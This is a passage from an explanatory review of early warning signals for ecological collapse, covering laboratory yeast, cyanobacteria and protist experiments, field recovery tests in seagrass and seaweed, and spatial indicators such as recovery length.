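To find when collapse began, the researchers divided each day's population density by the previous day's. As conditions worsen, this ratio stays slightly below 1 because the population keeps settling to a lower density. Past the fold, the population has no stable density to settle to and the ratio drops sharply, so they took a ratio below 0.5 as the start of collapse. This threshold is stricter than the growth rate of 1 used in the water-flea experiment. The dilution group crossed it on day 16, at a dilution factor of 1,569,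 and the sucrose group on day 20, at 0.11 per cent sucrose. Both values are close to the folds mapped in constant conditions, at about 1,600 and 0.12 per cent.

### How strong the trends were

The researchers computed the coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation time across 20 replicates each day. They measured the trends with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of days in which the statistic rose minus the share in which it fell.

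| Statistic | τ as dilution rose | τ as sucrose fell |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.71 (p < 0.001) | 0.59 (p < 0.001) |
| Autocorrelation time | 0.27 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

A τ of 0.71 means that the later reading was higher in about 85 per cent of pairs. At 0.09 the figure is about 55 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The controls showed no trend in either statistic.

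Dai and colleagues describe both statistics as increasing before both collapses, which somewhat overstates the evidence for autocorrelation time. A sharp rise in the last few days adds little to Kendall's τ, because τ does not depend on the size of a change, but an observer partway through the decline would not have known that the rise was coming. Twenty replicates also give an imprecise estimate of a correlation. A true day-to-day correlation of 0.6 would often be estimated at between 0.45 and 0.75, which corresponds to an autocorrelation time of 1.3 to 3.5 days.

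The 20 replicates were a subset of 36, chosen to leave out cultures on the edges of the plates. The full set showed similar trends with larger increases. Lasting differences between cultures may account for the extra increase, so the subset's figures are probably more reliable.

The trends alone don't show that dilution gives the clearer warning. With 16 and 20 days of readings, chance moves τ by roughly 0.17 in either direction, and the two values for the coefficient of variation differ by only 0.12. Successive readings are also not independent, which makes the p values too small. The speed of deterioration might matter too, and there is no obvious way to tell whether 10 per cent more dilution is a faster change than 20 per cent less sucrose.

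### Comparing at equal loss of resilience

The researchers measured the signals again in constant conditions to remove the effect of how quickly conditions changed. They let populations settle at nine sucrose concentrations, with 21 to 53 replicates at each, and compared the results with the earlier measurements at fixed dilution factors.

Comparing the two drivers still required a common scale, because a dilution factor and a sugar concentration have different units, and halfway to the fold along one is not necessarily comparable with halfway along the other. The lowest constant sucrose concentration, 0.16 per cent, was a third higher than the concentration at the fold, while the dilution series ran right up to the fold. A weaker signal under sucrose could therefore mean only that the measurements stopped farther from the fold.

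Dai and colleagues therefore compared the signals at equal loss of resilience. For yeast, resilience is the gap between the stable and unstable population densities, measured in cells per microlitre under every driver. It is also more useful to managers, since a storm or a spill can destroy a population well before it reaches the fold. For the same loss of resilience, the coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation time both rose more under dilution than under sucrose loss. Conditions were constant, so the speed of change cannot explain the difference.

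Results from an engineered gene circuit offer some support for using one measure of resilience for many kinds of shock. In *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation*, researchers exposed cells to eight shocks, including salt, ethanol and heat. At each setting of the driver, a single basin boundary fitted the results of all eight shocks, and this boundary moved closer to the stable state as the driver approached the bifurcation.

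The best measure of resilience depends on whether shocks kill a fixed number of cells or a fixed share of the population. Suppose a population has a stable density of 1,000 and an unstable density of 100, and worsening conditions halve both. The number of cells it can lose without collapsing falls from 900 to 450, but the share it can lose stays at 90 per cent. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of the two densities may be the better measure if shocks remove a fixed share. Their ranking of the drivers uses the difference, and it might change if they used the ratio.

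### The stability–resilience diagram

The researchers estimated the recovery rate, which they call stability, to explain why the drivers differed. They plotted each day's density against the previous day's and measured the slope near the stable density. The slope is the fraction of a small deviation that remains after a day, so a slope of 0.5 gives a recovery rate of 0.69 per day. This estimate is a partly independent check on the warning signals because it comes from the growth curve, not from the spread among replicates.

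They then drew a diagram with resilience on the horizontal axis and recovery rate on the vertical, where each constant environment is a point. A healthy population sits at the upper right, with a wide, steep basin, and the fold sits at the origin, where both quantities are zero. As one driver worsens, the population moves from the upper right to the origin. Every driver that ends in a fold leads to the origin, but the path can differ between drivers.

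At one extreme, the basin stays wide while its floor flattens. Recovery slows early, and the warning signals appear while the population can still survive a large shock. At the other extreme, the basin narrows but its sides stay steep, so recovery remains fast and the signals appear only when little resilience is left. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each driver has halved the resilience, but the first has cut the recovery rate to a fifth of its original value and the second to four fifths. Autocorrelation time is the inverse of the recovery rate, so it is now five times as long under the first driver but only a quarter longer under the second.

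Measured dilution was closest to the flattening extreme, and sucrose loss was closest to the narrowing one. The researchers added salt as a third driver, this time as a constant stress of up to about 18 grams per litre rather than a one-day shock. Its path fell between the other two, as did its coefficient of variation at a given loss of resilience. This agrees with the explanation but is a weak test of it, because salt would still have had a one-in-three chance of falling in the middle if the two rankings were unrelated.

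Recovery rate and resilience fell together under all three drivers, so the signals moved in the right direction each time. But the same loss of resilience produced different amounts of warning depending on the driver.

### Faster recovery in a smaller basin

Recovery rate and resilience have to decline together only close to a fold. Farther away nothing forces them to, and that is where a warning would be most useful. A simplified version of a model in the supplement to the yeast experiment shows how they can come apart:

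dx/dt = px − qx²

The population x has an unstable state at zero and a stable one at p/q. Its resilience, measured as the distance between them, is therefore p/q, and its recovery rate is p. Raising q alone reduces resilience and leaves the recovery rate unchanged. If p also rises, but by a smaller proportion, recovery speeds up while resilience falls.

| p | q | Resilience, p/q | Recovery rate, p | Autocorrelation over one time step | Recovery rate × resilience² |
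|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Between the first row and the last, the population becomes less safe, although an observer would conclude the opposite because autocorrelation falls from 0.74 to 0.55. The basin shrinks, so one large shock can destroy the population more easily. Recovery is faster, but not by enough to make up for the smaller basin. The last column is proportional to the depth of the valley, which determines how well the population withstands a long series of small shocks, and it halves.

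Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of their yeast. They lowered the dilution factor from 1,000 to 600, which helps the population, while cutting the carrying capacity by 70 per cent, which harms it. Resilience fell while the recovery rate rose, so the warning signals would have faded. They suggest the same could happen to a wildlife population whose habitat keeps breaking up while people hunt it less. Recovery must slow again as a population nears a fold, but by then it may have little resilience left.

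The laboratory measurements support part of this. They include one condition with high resilience and slow recovery, and another with low resilience and fast recovery. Resilience and recovery speed fell together under each single driver, so these conditions must lie on different drivers' paths, and moving a population from the first to the second would mean changing two drivers. The measurements therefore support the net result of such a move, but the path between the two conditions comes from the model. The researchers never moved living populations along it to see whether their fluctuations shrank.

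### One driver can be enough

Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe a related failure with only one driver. If a basin keeps its depth but becomes k times narrower, its sides steepen, and random shocks of the same size push the system out k² times sooner. Variance and autocorrelation fall even as the risk of escape rises. They simulated a population that does badly when sparse, steadily losing territory to a competitor. Variance and autocorrelation both dropped by more than half, and none of the 5,000 simulated populations survived past time 871.

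For a manager of that population, though, a head count would have been more useful than either of two standard indicators, the variance and the coefficient of variation. By time 871, the territory and the equilibrium population had shrunk to about a tenth of their original sizes. The standard deviation in this model is roughly proportional to the square root of the territory's size, so the coefficient of variation should have about tripled while the variance was falling.

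Titus and colleagues also concede that speeding up is a false alarm if the basin deepens as it narrows. They conclude that an analyst needs a faithful model of the system before relying on either slowing down or speeding up as a warning. This removes much of the appeal of generic indicators, which were supposed to work without such a model.

### What a test under one driver establishes

If a laboratory set an alarm at the coefficient of variation yeast shows when rising dilution has halved its resilience, the same alarm would go off under sucrose loss only after the population had lost more than half of its resilience. With two drivers moving in opposite directions, it might not go off until very late. An indicator validated under one driver therefore needs testing again under another, even in the same species and the same flask. A missing signal is particularly hard to interpret, and *Early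 Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* warns against treating a lack of clear signals as evidence that a system is far from a transition.

The dependence on the driver also appears outside yeast models. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* compared indicators in simulations on 35 networks. The coefficient of variation performed very well when the driver was stress, but only under some conditions when the driver was the other control parameter.

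Predicting the effect of a new stress may not always require a full set of experiments. Dai and colleagues represented sucrose loss crudely, as a lower carrying capacity or slower growth at low density, and their model still gave a path with less early slowing than dilution did. A rough model might show which stresses are likely to narrow a basin without flattening it. But they were modeling a single species whose growth they had measured in detail, and it is less clear that a rough model of a lake would get the shape of the path right.

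### Later experiments with several stressors

Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, compared the effects of two stresses on the single-celled *Paramecium caudatum*, with ten populations in each treatment. One treatment received more copper every day for ten days, and the other received five predatory flatworms at once. Under copper, the coefficient of variation began to differ from the controls 26 hours, or just over one generation, before collapse. Under predation, it differed from the controls from the moment the flatworms arrived, but it varied widely and showed no clear pattern before collapse.

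The signal again seems to depend on the driver, but the copper built up gradually and the predators were added suddenly, so either the type of stress or how quickly it was applied could explain the result. Adding copper all at once to some populations and predators gradually to others would separate the two explanations. Cerini and colleagues also applied the stresses to different populations, so their experiment does not test the combined effect.

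Other experiments have combined stresses, mainly to learn how the combination affects an ecosystem or its threshold. *Warming lowers critical thresholds for multiple stressor–induced shifts between aquatic primary producers* tested warming, nitrate and pesticides, singly and together, in small tanks where algae can replace water plants. *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario*, by Carrier-Belleau, Pascal and colleagues (2023), likewise reports an earlier tipping point when stressors combine. In 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences described an experiment in 48 artificial ponds, in which warming, nutrients and the insecticide imidacloprid together simplified food webs. If a second stress lowers the threshold, a safe limit worked out for the first stress alone will be too high, regardless of how the warning signals behave.

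Dai and colleagues simulated a path in which one driver eases as another worsens. As of 2026, no experiment appears to have taken living populations along that path while recording variance and autocorrelation. The yeast system seems well suited to such a test. Replicates could start at a dilution factor of 1,000 in plentiful sucrose and move step by step to a factor of 600 in scarce sucrose, with a salt shock at each step to measure their remaining resilience.

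## Disturbing a system on purpose to time its recovery

Variance and autocorrelation measure slow recovery only indirectly, and other factors, such as more variable weather, can also change them. An experimenter can instead remove a known share of a population and time its recovery. Van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances*, call this direct timing the most reliable way to identify critical slowing down.

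If a small disturbance moves the population a distance y₀ from its stable state, the distance remaining after time t is

y(t) = y₀·e^(−kt)

where k is the recovery rate. Fitting this curve to a few counts gives k, and the distance halves every 0.69/k days. Suppose that a population loses 10 per cent of its members and the gap halves in 2 days, so k is 0.35 per day. Later, in worse conditions, the same loss takes 8 days to halve and k is 0.087. The two recoveries differ most after about five days, when the first population is back to 98 per cent of its usual size and the second to 94 per cent. Counts accurate to 1 per cent would separate them easily, but counts accurate to 10 per cent would not.

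Detecting the same change without disturbing the population takes far more data. The change would raise the autocorrelation of daily counts from 0.71 to 0.92, and telling those values apart with reasonable confidence would take about 60 counts in each condition. Disturbing the population has less of an advantage if the disturbance is no larger than the population's natural fluctuations.

### Cyanobacteria that shade one another

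In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart and colleagues (2012) exposed cyanobacteria, photosynthetic bacteria common in lakes, to increasing light stress and repeatedly diluted them to see how quickly they grew back. Recovery slowed as the population approached its tipping point.

Cyanobacteria need light, but too much damages their photosynthetic machinery. In a dense culture, the cells nearest the lamp protect the rest by shading them. Once the light is too strong for the shade to compensate, the culture loses some biomass, the remaining cells receive even more light, and the decline accelerates. As with yeast in sucrose, a dense population can persist where a sparse one dies out.

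van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, model such a culture in a chemostat, a vessel that fresh medium flushes continuously. The model cells can grow by at most 0.49 per day and losses remove 0.4 per day, so the population is steady when growth averages 0.4 across the vessel. It follows from their equations that the recovery rate is 0.4 minus the growth rate of the cells farthest from the lamp. Extra cells normally deepen the shade there, which slows growth and brings the density back down. Stronger light makes the far side brighter, and its cells grow faster. At the fold they grow as fast as the average, so extra shade no longer slows the culture.

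Solving the equations with the published parameter values gives the figures below. Light is in micromoles of photons per square metre per second.

| Light | Stable biomass (g/m³) | Recovery rate (per day) | Days for a small loss to halve | Largest sudden loss the culture survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21.4 | 0.17 | 4 | 67% |
| 800 | 21.8 | 0.13 | 5 | 47% |
| 900 | 21.5 | 0.10 | 7 | 36% |
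| 1,000 | 20.6 | 0.06 | 12 | 21% |

The fold is at a light level of about 1,050. Between 600 and 1,000, the biomass varies by less than 6 per cent, but the time a small loss takes to halve triples. Timing a recovery is most useful in a population like this, where counting the model cells would give almost no warning. The starving water fleas, by contrast, were visibly declining before they died out.

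A single slow recovery doesn't show what the danger is, though. At a light level of 100, the model culture is short of light and recovers at 0.08 per day, more slowly than at 900. Someone who measured only that rate would not know whether to turn the lamp up or down. The model culture also collapses if the light rises from 100 to 800 faster than about 50 units a day, because the cells can't build up shade quickly enough. There is no fold between those levels, so a culture given time to adjust would survive at 800.

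### Did the cyanobacteria have a fold?

Boettiger and colleagues write that the yeast experiment demonstrated a fold, but that "models suggest" one for the cyanobacteria. The distinction matters because light damage might slow regrowth even in a population that has no tipping point.

A follow-up experiment partly answers the objection. *Data from hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* reports that light-stressed cyanobacteria had two alternative stable states and that the population's recovery lagged when researchers improved the conditions again. This is direct evidence for the kind of system the model describes. However, the cells also adapted to strong light, departed from the path theory predicted and avoided extinction.

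Adaptation is a particular problem for this method because the measurements take longest near the tipping point. At a light level of 1,000, the model culture would take about 50 days to recover from a 10 per cent loss to a 1 per cent loss. If the cells adapt in that time, the tipping point moves before the experimenter has finished timing the recovery.

### What a large disturbance measures

Recovery follows the exponential curve only after small disturbances. In the simple fold equation, dx/dt = m − x², setting m to 0.04 gives a recovery rate of 0.4 and puts the unstable state 0.4 below the stable one. A disturbance covering a tenth of that distance halves in 1.9 time units, close to the 1.7 that the recovery rate implies. A disturbance covering three quarters of the distance takes 4.0 time units to halve, because the system starts near the unstable state, where it moves slowly. Calculating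 the recovery rate from that halving time would give 0.17 instead of 0.4.

Recovery time after a fixed disturbance depends on both the system's recovery rate and its resilience, meaning how large a disturbance it can withstand. As the basin of attraction shrinks, the same loss pushes the system closer to the basin's edge, which slows the measured recovery in addition to the fall in recovery rate. This may make the warning stronger, but it makes the two effects hard to separate. The one-day exposure of yeast to salt was a large disturbance of this kind and mainly tested resilience.

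Large disturbances can still be informative if the experimenter tracks the speed of recovery at each density. Ghadami and colleagues did this with yeast populations that were dying out at dilution factors of 1,600 to 1,800, with seven replicates at each factor. The populations declined most slowly at around 39,000 cells per microlitre. The researchers inferred that if they lowered the dilution further, a surviving population would reappear at about that density or above.

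### Clearing plots in the field

Removing 10 per cent of the plants across a whole lake is rarely practical. Van de Leemput and colleagues instead suggest removing all the vegetation from a small area and timing its regrowth. In their simulations of a harvested resource, these cleared areas recovered more slowly as harvesting pushed the whole landscape towards collapse.

Strictly speaking, this is not critical slowing down, because the cleared patch has already crossed into the bare state's basin and would stay bare if isolated. It recovers only because plants spread in from outside, so the result also depends on how fast they spread and on the size of the clearing.

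Field experiments have mostly compared places under different amounts of stress. In *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, van Belzen and colleagues (2017) found that marsh plants regrew more slowly where the tide flooded them more. Intertidal seagrass is instead more stressed on higher ground, which spends longer out of the water and dries out.

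El-Hacen, Bouma and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass*, tested this in a meadow of *Zostera noltii* off Mauritania. They set up three blocks at a high site and three at a low site. Each block had nine cleared plots of 1 square metre, plus one cleared plot and one uncleared control of 9 square metres each. The researchers killed all the seagrass in the cleared plots by covering them with plastic for two weeks, then estimated seagrass cover roughly every month for two years.

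Seagrass grew in from the edges. The researchers measured how fast the edges advanced in winter and spring, when nearly all the regrowth took place.

| Plot | Low site (mm per day) | High site (mm per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 9 m² | 0.23 | 0.03 |

After two years the low plots had almost fully recovered and none of the high plots had. El-Hacen and colleagues report that recovery was 6.38 times slower at the high site, which matches the average of a fivefold difference in the small plots and a nearly eightfold difference in the large ones. The difference between the sites is convincing, but its exact size is uncertain. The large-plot rate of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.1, and the speeds are hard to reconcile with the cover estimates. At 0.51 millimetres a day, the edges of a small plot would need about 980 days to meet, yet the small low plots had closed within two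 years.

It is less certain whether the difference means that seagrass at the high site is closer to a tipping point. Earlier die-offs in the area happened mainly on high ground, which supports that idea. But there was only one site at each height, and the low site's sediment had more than twice as much organic matter, so seagrass at the high site may have grown back more slowly because the sediment was poorer. Large deposits of sediment also coincided with losses of cover during the experiment, especially at the high site, so some of the slow recovery there may reflect new damage. Comparing several heights, up to one where cleared plots never recover, would be a better test.

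El-Hacen and colleagues warn that recovery tests on small plots will underestimate slowing down and overestimate resilience. In their data, the difference between the sites looks larger in the large plots, but this is hard to judge because the rate of 0.03 is uncertain.

### When the test does the damage

A disturbance large enough to give a clear signal may cause the collapse that the test is meant to warn of. In simulations by van de Leemput and colleagues, clearing 5 per cent of a landscape triggered a general collapse at lower harvest rates than clearing 1 per cent did. If the plants spread slowly, even the smaller clearing could spread across the whole landscape before the fold. Measured recovery slowed as the landscape approached the point where that particular clearing would tip it, so the measurement gives the distance to a tipping point that depends partly on the disturbance the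 experimenter chose.

Repeated small disturbances can also add up. In the cyanobacteria model, diluting the culture by 10 per cent every five days adds an average loss of about 0.02 per day. The cells have little spare growth to offset this loss, so the fold drops from a light level of about 1,050 to about 770. At a light level of 800, a culture that could otherwise live indefinitely would slowly die out because of the repeated dilutions. Diluting every 40 days would lower the fold only to about 1,010, but conditions could change a great deal between readings.

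*Recovery-induced tipping in Stommel's kicked ocean box model* (2026) describes a related risk in a simple model of ocean circulation. Repeatedly disturbing the salinity at a moderate rate moved the model into a different state, where it stayed after the disturbances stopped. When the disturbances were more frequent, the model could return to its original state after they stopped, so disturbing it more often does not always do more damage.

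Disturbing a system also interferes with the passive signals. *Experimental Perturbations Modify the Performance of Early Warning Indicators of Regime Shift* (Benedetti-Cecchi, Tamburello and colleagues, 2015) reports a seven-year study of rocky shores where large algae form a canopy over smaller species. The researchers removed different amounts of the canopy, which let low mats of turf algae invade. *Experimental evidence of spatial signatures of approaching regime shifts in macroalgal canopies* (Rindi, Dal Bello and Benedetti-Cecchi, 2018) puts the tipping point in such a system at about 75 per cent canopy loss.

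The 2015 experiment tested statistical indicators, not recovery times. Autocorrelation, standard deviation and skewness in the cover beneath the canopy all rose significantly as the system approached the threshold. The researchers then added a short disturbance to the lasting loss of canopy, and several plots switched back and forth between canopy and turf. Overall variance increased, but autocorrelation did not respond. Variance measured in a deliberately disturbed system will therefore partly reflect the disturbance itself. In a power analysis, which estimates how often a method would detect a real effect, autocorrelation performed better when fluctuations were mild, and standard deviation performed better when they were strong.

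Researchers can't ethically or practically disturb some systems. *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks* (2025) uses a simulation of West Nile virus to time how long infection lasts after infected birds or mosquitoes enter a disease-free population. Infection lasted longer as conditions approached the threshold for an epidemic. Health officials could not release infected mosquitoes to repeat the test, but they might be able to time how long naturally introduced infections last.

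van de Leemput and colleagues likewise suggest using wildfires, disease outbreaks and coral bleaching as natural experiments. This avoids the risk of causing a collapse but gives up control over the size and place of each disturbance. In their simulations, recovery rates from random clearings in an uneven landscape still fell on average as collapse approached, but they varied widely. Correcting for the size of each clearing reduced the variation. A ranger comparing two forest fires would therefore need to know how much each had burned, and would need records of many more fires before reading a slower regrowth as a warning.

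## Warning signs in connected populations

Surveying many patches of a landscape in one day can yield as many measurements as monitoring a single population for years. Each patch of a forest or a stretch of coast has its own recent history of random shocks, so if the patches are alike, the spread of densities among them estimates the same variance as a long record of one patch. Lei Dai told MIT News that satellite images or a field survey can provide such data.

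The patches resemble the replicate flasks in the earlier experiments, except that seeds, larvae or cells move between them. This movement provides a second signal, the correlation between neighbouring patches. A surplus in one patch spills into the next, and if recovery is slow, it spreads further before it fades, making neighbouring patches more alike. *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, which sets out methods for spatial patterns, treats such changes as another sign of slow recovery. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* includes a related measure, the spectral density ratio, which compares the strength of broad variations across a landscape with that of fine ones. Slower recovery should raise this ratio.

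### Yeast in a line

Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013), in *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, tested these ideas in the yeast system whose fold they already knew. They linked populations in a line by exchanging cells between neighbours daily, and followed them as conditions approached the tipping point. Two indicators based on fluctuations rose before the connected populations collapsed, but less than in isolated populations.

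The researchers suggested that dispersal had reduced the local variation. If one patch happens to have more cells than its neighbours, it sends out more cells than it receives. The surplus therefore shrinks through both dispersal and the population's own recovery, and only the recovery slows down near the tipping point.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that every patch in a long line recovers at rate k and loses cells to each neighbour at rate d. If y is a patch's deviation from its stable density, then

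dy/dt = −k·y + d·(y on the left + y on the right − 2y) + random shocks

If shocks are independent and equally large in every patch, the variance of an isolated patch is proportional to 1/k, and that of a connected patch is proportional to 1/√(k(k + 4d)). When k is much smaller than d, reducing the recovery rate to a quarter of its value quadruples the variance of an isolated patch but only doubles that of a connected one. The variance of the connected patch rises less because slower recovery, which lets shocks accumulate for longer, also gives them time to spread over more patches.

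The dampening is weaker in a short line, because the effects of a shock have nowhere further to spread once they reach both ends. With only two patches, a tenfold fall in k from a starting value equal to d would raise the variance about eightfold, compared with tenfold in an isolated patch. *Tipping Cascades in a Multi-patch System with Noise and Spatial Coupling* found the same pattern in simulations of two connected patches. Variance, autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation all tended to rise before tipping, but more dispersal made the increases smaller and more gradual.

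The coefficient of variation still had a median Kendall's τ close to 1 at every level of dispersal. However, τ does not measure the size of the rise. A small, steady increase can give a high τ in a simulation, but counting errors can hide it in the field.

### Recovery length

Dai and colleagues proposed another indicator, recovery length, which does not depend on fluctuations. It is the distance from a permanently bad patch over which the population returns to its normal density, and is the spatial counterpart of recovery time.

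Cells that move into the bad patch tend to die there, so the patches beside it lose more cells than they get back. Further away, growth makes up the loss. Let y now be the shortfall in density at a distance x from the bad patch, and let D measure how quickly cells disperse. The shortfall stays constant where the cells' spreading and the population's recovery balance:

D·(d²y/dx²) = k·y

The solution that fades with distance is y = y₀·e^(−x/L), where y₀ is the shortfall at the edge and

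L = √(D/k)

L is the recovery length, the distance over which the shortfall shrinks to 37 per cent. The square root arises because a shortfall lasts about 1/k, and cells moving at random spread a distance that grows with the square root of time. If D is 0.2 square patches per day and k is 0.2 per day, L is 1 patch. If k falls fourfold, to 0.05 per day, L doubles to 2 patches. As k approaches zero at a fold, L grows without limit.

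The table shows the same model's results for a long line of patches with D = 0.2. Standard deviations are relative to the first-row value for an isolated patch.

| Recovery rate (per day) | Standard deviation, isolated patch | Standard deviation, connected patch | Correlation between neighbours | Recovery length (patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 2 |
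| 0.0125 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 4 |

In a connected population, recovery length quadruples while the standard deviation only about doubles. Dispersal therefore weakens variance as a warning sign, but recovery length grows as much as the standard deviation would in an isolated population.

In this model, the correlation between neighbouring patches equals e^(−1/L), so in principle it contains the same information as recovery length, but it is harder to measure. With 20 patches, its sampling error is about 0.2, so a single survey could hardly distinguish 0.38 from 0.61. Recovery length comes from average densities, which take far less data to estimate than a correlation. The model puts the density two patches away from an almost empty patch at about 85 per cent of normal in the first row and 63 per cent in the second. If random fluctuations were around 10 per cent, a few replicate lines would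 be enough to tell these apart.

Estimating variance from a survey also becomes harder as neighbouring patches become more alike. For this purpose, 100 adjacent patches are equivalent to about 75 independent ones in the first row of the table and about 24 in the last. Successive counts of one population have the same problem. An observer can easily reduce it in space by surveying patches far apart, but counts far apart in time take years to collect.

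### How well it worked in yeast

In the yeast experiment, recovery length increased substantially before the populations collapsed. Dai and colleagues concluded that, in populations spread over space, recovery length could provide a better warning than the fluctuation-based signals. In the thesis *Spatio-temporal dynamics before population collapse*, Dai (2014) claims only that it can provide a warning signal.

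The modest claim seems safer because conditions were close to ideal for measuring an average density at each distance. The fold and the position of the bad patch were both known, and every good patch received the same treatment. Measuring variance also requires similar patches, but not a bad patch, so the two indicators were compared using different information.

A permanently bad patch is also a large disturbance, so the distance at which density reaches half its normal value may depend on both the recovery rate and the width of the basin of attraction, as with recovery times after large losses. Fitting a curve to the outer patches would isolate the recovery rate better, but the shortfalls in density there are smaller and harder to measure.

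An empty region can even expand into a thriving one. In the picture of a ball in a landscape, this can start once the empty state's valley is deeper than the thriving state's, which can happen well before the thriving state disappears at the fold. Recovery length, if it includes the patches near the edge, would then grow before this earlier collapse. A manager with a dead zone next to a healthy population would probably want that warning, but it wouldn't measure the distance to the fold.

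### A field test on seaweed

In *Ecological feedback mechanisms and variable disturbance regimes*, Maggi, Puccinelli and Benedetti-Cecchi describe how turf algae on rocky shores can keep a lost canopy of larger algae from returning. Turf grows quickly and traps sediment, which makes it harder for young canopy algae to establish. They cleared the canopy alga *Cystoseira* from plots in rock pools. Fourteen months after the clearing stopped, these plots still had less *Cystoseira*, although it had begun to grow back.

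Rindi's doctoral thesis, *Vectors of change leading to tipping points in marine benthic ecosystems* (2016), tested recovery length outside the laboratory on this kind of shore. The work also appeared as an article in 2017. Rindi damaged patches of *Cystoseira amentacea* canopy and compared areas along a gradient of canopy loss, measuring how far turf spread from the damaged patches into the better canopy around them. That distance was the recovery length, and the turf was the equivalent of low density in the yeast experiment.

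Recovery length increased markedly as the canopy became more degraded, as theory predicts. (The thesis abstract states the hypothesis as a decrease, presumably by mistake.) This evidence is valuable because waves, weather and the mixture of species all varied naturally. But the other spatial warning indicators also increased markedly, so the experiment gives less support to the idea that recovery length is a better indicator. The experiment compared areas with different amounts of canopy, and did not show how much warning there would be as a single shore deteriorated.

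Dispersal could account for part of the increase. Since L = √(D/k), a fourfold rise in dispersal doubles recovery length even if the recovery rate is unchanged. A thinner canopy admits more light and may help turf spread, so measuring the speed of that spread separately would make the result easier to interpret. The kind of turf might matter too. Maggi and colleagues found that one species, *Dictyopteris polypodioides*, dominated the cleared plots by growing larger and intercepting more light than other turf algae.

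Rindi's thesis also describes experiments on biofilm, a thin layer of microscopic algae on rock. The biofilm took longer to recover from small disturbances along a gradient of warming, but the indirect statistical indicators did not show this slowing. Experiments along a gradient of grazing gave some support for rising variance through time. Van Belzen and colleagues likewise favoured direct measurements over spatial variance or autocorrelation in their marsh study. They used aerial images to time vegetation recovery and checked the pattern with transplanted plants in Europe and North America. Recovery length has some of the advantages of a direct measurement because it tracks a population's response to a known disturbance.

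### When the habitat has no sharp edge

To measure recovery length, an observer needs to know where good habitat ends and bad habitat begins, and the change has to be abrupt compared with that length. The edge of a clear-cut forest or the boundary between a marine reserve and a heavily fished area might qualify, but many natural boundaries are gradual.

If the density a habitat can support rises evenly from zero to normal over ten patches, the population's density in the simple model follows this slope almost exactly, whether the recovery length is 1 patch or 2. It departs from the slope only by rounding off at each end, by about 5 per cent of normal density when the recovery length is 1 patch and 10 per cent when it is 2. An observer who mistook the slope for a recovery curve would mainly be measuring the change in habitat.

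Permanent differences between patches also obscure changes in variance. If habitat quality alone makes densities vary by 20 per cent and random fluctuations alone make them vary by 10 per cent, the total spread is about 22 per cent. Doubling the fluctuations raises it to only 28 per cent. Subtracting each patch's long-term average would remove these differences, but estimating those averages takes repeated surveys, so the observer would again need a record through time.

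Dryland plants form patches because they affect the supply of water around them, and this permanent pattern may itself be informative. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* reviews work by Kéfi and colleagues on Mediterranean vegetation, in which patch sizes followed a power law (many small patches and progressively fewer large ones) except at degraded sites. This could help a manager recognize degraded land, but only if the manager knows what healthy vegetation looks like in that region. Spatial indicators have also been inconsistent in lakes, and repeated whole-lake experiments by Carpenter's group in Peter Lake gave conflicting results.

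The warning signal can survive uneven conditions. In the simulated landscapes of van de Leemput and colleagues, local recovery rates varied widely, partly because of where the disturbance occurred and how many neighbours the disturbed patch had. An observer with a map of how the patches connect could record both factors and allow for them.

A healthy neighbour can also weaken the warning signal. Two connected patches might each recover at 0.2 per day and exchange cells at the same rate. If conditions worsen in one patch until its own recovery rate is zero, the slowest recovery in the pair falls only to about 0.08 per day, because the healthy patch keeps supplying cells. The weaker signal is partly correct, since the neighbour does postpone the collapse. But if a storm or clearing then destroyed the healthy patch, the other would collapse without its fluctuations having grown as much as they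 would in an isolated population.

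## Body size and abundance in collapsing protist populations

Most warning signals in the earlier laboratory experiments came from counts of organisms. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) also measured body size. They starved a single-celled predator to extinction and tested whether combining its shrinking body size with the usual statistics gave a more accurate warning than counts alone.

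The researchers set up 60 populations of *Didinium nasutum*, a predatory protist, in tubes holding 10 millilitres. Each day they gave every population about 300 *Paramecium caudatum*, another protist, which the predators could finish within 24 hours. From day 18 they cut the ration to zero at a steady rate in three groups, while a fourth group kept its full ration until day 45. Every day they took a tenth of the liquid from each tube, counted the predators in it and measured their widths with an imaging device.

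| Treatment | Populations that established | Populations with a dated tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Constant food | 11 | 1 |
| Food cut to zero over 20 days | 8 | 5 |
| Over 15 days | 9 | 4 |
| Over 10 days | 9 | 7 |

All 26 starved populations died out, but the growth-rate method from the water-flea experiment detected a tipping point in only 16. Clements and Ozgul analysed those 16 and ten controls, leaving out the one control that appeared to tip. Excluding it may have lowered the false-alarm rate a little, since a population whose growth falters seems more likely than most to trigger an alarm.

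### Why hungry cells shrink first

A predator that catches too little prey loses mass before it dies, and smaller individuals may also reproduce less. The population declines only once deaths outnumber births, so mean body size can drop while abundance still looks normal. Body size may also vary more, because some individuals get more of the remaining food than others.

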